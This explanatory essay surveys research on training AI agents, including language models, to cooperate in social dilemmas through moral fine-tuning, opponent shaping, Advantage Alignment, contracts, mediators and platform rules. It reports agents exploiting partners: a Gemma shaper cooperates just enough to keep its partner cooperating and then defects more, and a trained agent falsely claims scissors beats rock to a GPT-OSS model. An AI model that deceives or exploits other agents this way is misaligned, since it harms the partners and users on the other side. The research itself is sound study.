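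Moral training may carry over to other tasks. In *Pedagogical Games*, a model fine-tuned only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated environments. This happened after training on repeated public goods games but not on two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games were about as complex as the model could handle. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant and colleagues' evidence of transfer is weaker because they tested their models on games similar to those used in training.

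### Shaping what the partner learns

A self-interested agent can also learn to cooperate if it takes into account how its behavior changes what its partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It began with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to do better against its partner's current strategy, while a LOLA learner does so against the strategy its partner will have after the partner's next update.

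Shaping can't help in a single round of our game. Column gains 1 by defecting whatever Row does, so nothing Row does can change the direction in which Column learns. With repetition, Row can respond to what Column did before. Suppose Row's probability of cooperating is *k* higher after Column cooperates than after Column defects. When Column cooperates, it gives up 1 now and gains 2*k* on average in the next round, which happens with probability *d*. Column therefore learns to cooperate if 2*kd* exceeds 1. If *d* is 0.8, *k* must be more than 0.625. LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat, for which *k* is 1.

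LOLA, the original method, is hard to use on language models. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that it requires knowledge of the partner's learning rule and looks only one update ahead. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation it needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, and even small language models have billions.

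Garcia Segura and colleagues replaced the calculation with learning from experience. Their shaper, a small Gemma model, played 20-round games with another copy of Gemma, which learned after each game. The shaper learned only after five games, from its total payoff, so it could profit from changes in its partner. Two ordinary learners had ended up with 1.00 each per round. The shaper got 3.96 and its partner got 0.10, which is close to the worst possible exploitation. The shaper cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually defected more.

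The same method produced mutual cooperation when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an extra reward for it. The partner then got 2.86, although its goal had not changed. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs favored an outcome where the shaper cooperated and its partner defected, much like the utilitarian Row above. Shaping can therefore serve either exploitation or cooperation.

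Piche and colleagues achieved the best-documented cooperative result with language models. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which uses an action's "advantage", meaning how much better than average it turned out for an agent. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

own advantage + *β* × partner's advantage × sum of own recent advantages

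The number *β* sets the strength of the added term, which makes actions that help the agent's partner more likely when the agent has been doing well and less likely when it has been doing badly. The formula trains reciprocity without requiring the agent to value its partner's payoff for its own sake.

With this term, Qwen models averaged 2.96 per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1.0, the payoff for constant defection, without it. In the coin game, models with the term averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy agents, which got 30.0. They earned less together than joint-payoff agents do, but lost far less to a selfish partner.

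A new agent trained to beat a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it instead. But an agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on a low reasoning setting, learned to exploit it. In this game, rock-paper-scissors determined which player valued the coins more. The trained agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim.

The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed output. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them. A developer can arrange that access among copies of its own model, but probably not with a competitor's model.

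Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues may have found a simpler way in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). They used ordinary reinforcement learning but trained agents against diverse partners, so the agents learned to adapt to a new partner during play. Adapting leaves an agent open to extortion, because its partner can make giving in more rewarding than resisting. When both agents adapt and pressure each other, they learn to cooperate. Diverse partners alone may not be enough, though. Piche and colleagues also trained their agents against varied opponents, all earlier versions of the agents themselves, and the agents still became greedy in every run without the added term.

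### Changing the rules during training

Some older experiments left the agents selfish and changed what they could do or earn while they learned. The agents were small neural networks or simpler learners, not language models.

In *adaptive mechanism design*, a planner pays or fines the learners after seeing their actions. In our game, a payment of more than 1 for cooperating makes a selfish agent learn to cooperate instead of defect. Baumann's planner had to learn which payments would work. Like a LOLA learner, it calculated how the agents would update next, then adjusted its payments so that those updates would raise the agents' total payoff. With the planner, the chance of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.004% to 98.7%. When the planner could only move payoffs between the players, the chance was 91.4%. The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining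 defection once defection was rare, so it eventually made few payments and imposed few fines.

*Formal contracts* let the agents agree to the payments. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (first released in 2022), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues have one agent propose a binding transfer of rewards, which takes effect if the others accept. They prove that if the agents can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible has the highest total payoff. In their training method, MOCA, the agents first practise under many contracts, then learn which ones to propose and accept. The researchers tested it with two, four and eight agents in settings that included simple dilemmas, traffic and pollution.

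In the experiments, people chose the form of the contracts in advance, and no agent could break one. As Ivanov and colleagues note, the algorithm learned how much to pay but not what to pay for. Agents can also divide a high total payoff very unequally. In our game, if only Row may propose a contract, it can offer one that fines a lone defector 2 and has Column pay Row 0.9 when both cooperate. Row then gets 2.9 and Column gets 1.1. Column accepts because it would get only 1 without a contract.

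In 2023, Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside the agents. The agents learned when to delegate to it, and the mediator learned how to act for each possible group of delegating agents. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without a mediator. With one, each agent delegated about 96% of the time, and when both delegated, the mediator cooperated for them about 98% of the time.

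Larger groups created a new problem. Suppose three agents can each pay 1 into a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally. If the mediator contributes for any two agents that delegate, the third can stay out and collect 4/3, more than the net gain of 1 it would get if all three contributed. The mediator should therefore contribute for a pair only three quarters of the time, which lowers the outsider's average gain to 1 and removes the reason to stay out.

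Ivanov and colleagues built two conditions into the mediator's training: agents should not lose by delegating, and outsiders should not gain by staying out. Whenever the mediator violated a condition, the algorithm gave that condition more weight. The table gives the agents' average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without the conditions | Mediator with the conditions |
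|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The length of the commitment also mattered. In a repeated version with three agents, the mediator with both conditions achieved 0.478 when agents could withdraw after every step and 0.986 when they had to delegate for ten steps at a time.

### What remains when the rules change

During training, a developer's reward for cooperating and a platform's payment for cooperating can have the same effect, since both add to the number the agent learns to raise. They may differ afterwards. The platform's payment stops when the agent leaves the platform, but the agent keeps what it has learned, at least until it learns something else.

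To test what happens when payments stop, Baumann switched off the planner after 4,000 games and let the agents play and learn for another 4,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the chance of mutual cooperation fell from 98.7% to 0.48%. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too, it stayed at 99.6%. In Chicken, where a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, it fell to 53.8% on average and varied widely between runs. Temporary payments can move learners to a good equilibrium of the base game, but they can't keep learners at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium without them.

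Each of these agents had a single adjustable number and kept learning after the payments ended. Many language models have fixed weights after deployment, so they might keep a habit that no longer benefits them. No study appears to have trained language models under enforced contracts and then tested them without enforcement.

What an agent learns would probably depend on whether its training includes games without contracts. If every game has a contract, an agent that always cooperates and one that cooperates only under a contract earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favor either. Adding games without contracts would make their rewards differ, but ordinary reinforcement learning would then teach the agent to defect in those games. To get an agent that uses contracts and also reciprocates without them, a developer would have to train for both.

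There is more evidence on whether agents can use contracts without special training. Models drafted and used contracts in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues and in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, although neither experiment trained them to do so. But language models were trained on a lot of text about contracts, so this is weak evidence that agents without that background could do the same. It also doesn't show that the models use contracts well, since the board game produced many one-sided bargains.

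### Who can change what

The best remedy in principle may be out of reach for whoever wants to apply it. The people involved control different things:

| Who | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How its own models learn, and their default instructions | Other companies' models, and most platforms' rules |
| Platform | Deposits, records, contracts and mediators on its own site | What visiting agents want, and what they do elsewhere |
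| Regulator | Duties of developers and platforms, and which agreements are enforceable | Conduct that it can't observe or that is outside its jurisdiction |
| User | Which agent to use, and what to tell it | The partner's agent, and usually the rules |

The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes mechanism design, which requires control over the environment, from shaping, in which an agent influences others only through its own actions. An agent's owner can therefore try shaping even if no platform will help and a competitor developed the other agent.

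The Foundation notes that whoever controls an environment may not want to promote cooperation there, and asks students to consider social media companies. Users may not want to promote it either, since they would probably prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them to one that always puts the common good first.

This preference can recreate the dilemma in the choice of agents. If both manufacturers choose agents that always cooperate, each gets 2, but either could get 3 by switching to a selfish agent. A reciprocating agent is easier to sell because, in a repeated game, it cooperates with others of its kind and loses only 1 to a constant defector, in the first round. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train agents to reciprocate rather than to cooperate unconditionally.

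### The case for rules, and its limits

The main argument for changing the rules is that no one can set every agent's motives in an open market. Ivanov and colleagues observe that an engineer can set a self-driving car's rewards but not those of its passengers. A contract or deposit can work on any developer's agents, including selfish agents. Changing the rules may also lead selection to favor cooperation. In simulations by Tewolde and colleagues, populations under effective mechanisms became almost fully cooperative as higher-earning models spread.

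Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue further that cooperation is a property of an equilibrium, not a capability that developers can scale up in a single model. They imagine competing reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and diners end up without tables in restaurants that are officially full but have empty seats. Each system does what its developer intended. Making one system more capable wouldn't help, and making one more considerate would mostly disadvantage its own users. A charge for unused bookings could help because it would apply to every system.

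Agents' traits still matter, however. Piche and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same repeated game and got either constant defection or near-constant cooperation, depending on a single term in the training formula. In both cases, cooperation was a property of the pair, but the developers determined what kind of pair it was through their choice of formula.

Rules also leave gaps, because a contract can't cover effort that nobody can measure, and an agent may meet partners where no contract is available. Someone has to write the rules, pay for enforcement and revise them. Trivedi and colleagues note that companies can change AI systems within days, while laws and institutions take months or years to adapt, and that an arrangement lasts only as long as participants accept it as legitimate. In the meantime, cooperation has to rely on the agents' own habits where the rules fall short.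 For our two manufacturers, a platform's deposit may be enough to protect reserves that an inspector can count, but whether an agent warns its partner early about a late delivery depends on how its developer trained it.

### Training agents to build institutions

Developers could also train agents to design and use rules. Trivedi and colleagues want researchers to treat institutions as a basic part of AI design, and to test AI systems alongside other systems that adapt. MOCA already trained agents to propose contracts as well as obey them. Language models could get better at this. In Niranjani and colleagues' experiment, groups of models that wrote their own rules never proposed that members pay to punish each other.

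Teaching agents to notice and propose missing safeguards seems the most promising use of training, because it adds to what the rules can do and doesn't require partners to have good motives. An agent that proposes a suitable deposit when one is needed can cooperate with a selfish stranger, as long as a platform or court will enforce the deposit. Users would also want to pay for this skill.

Like shaping, though, it can be used to take most of the gain as well as to cooperate. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff has reason to learn to write the contract that leaves Column with 1.1. A developer could score proposals on what both sides gain, but a competitor may not, and the competitor's agents would then get better deals for their users. A platform can limit this for every agent at once, for example by letting both sides propose contracts and choosing between them at random. If Row and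 Column each propose the version of that contract that favors them, each gets 2 on average.
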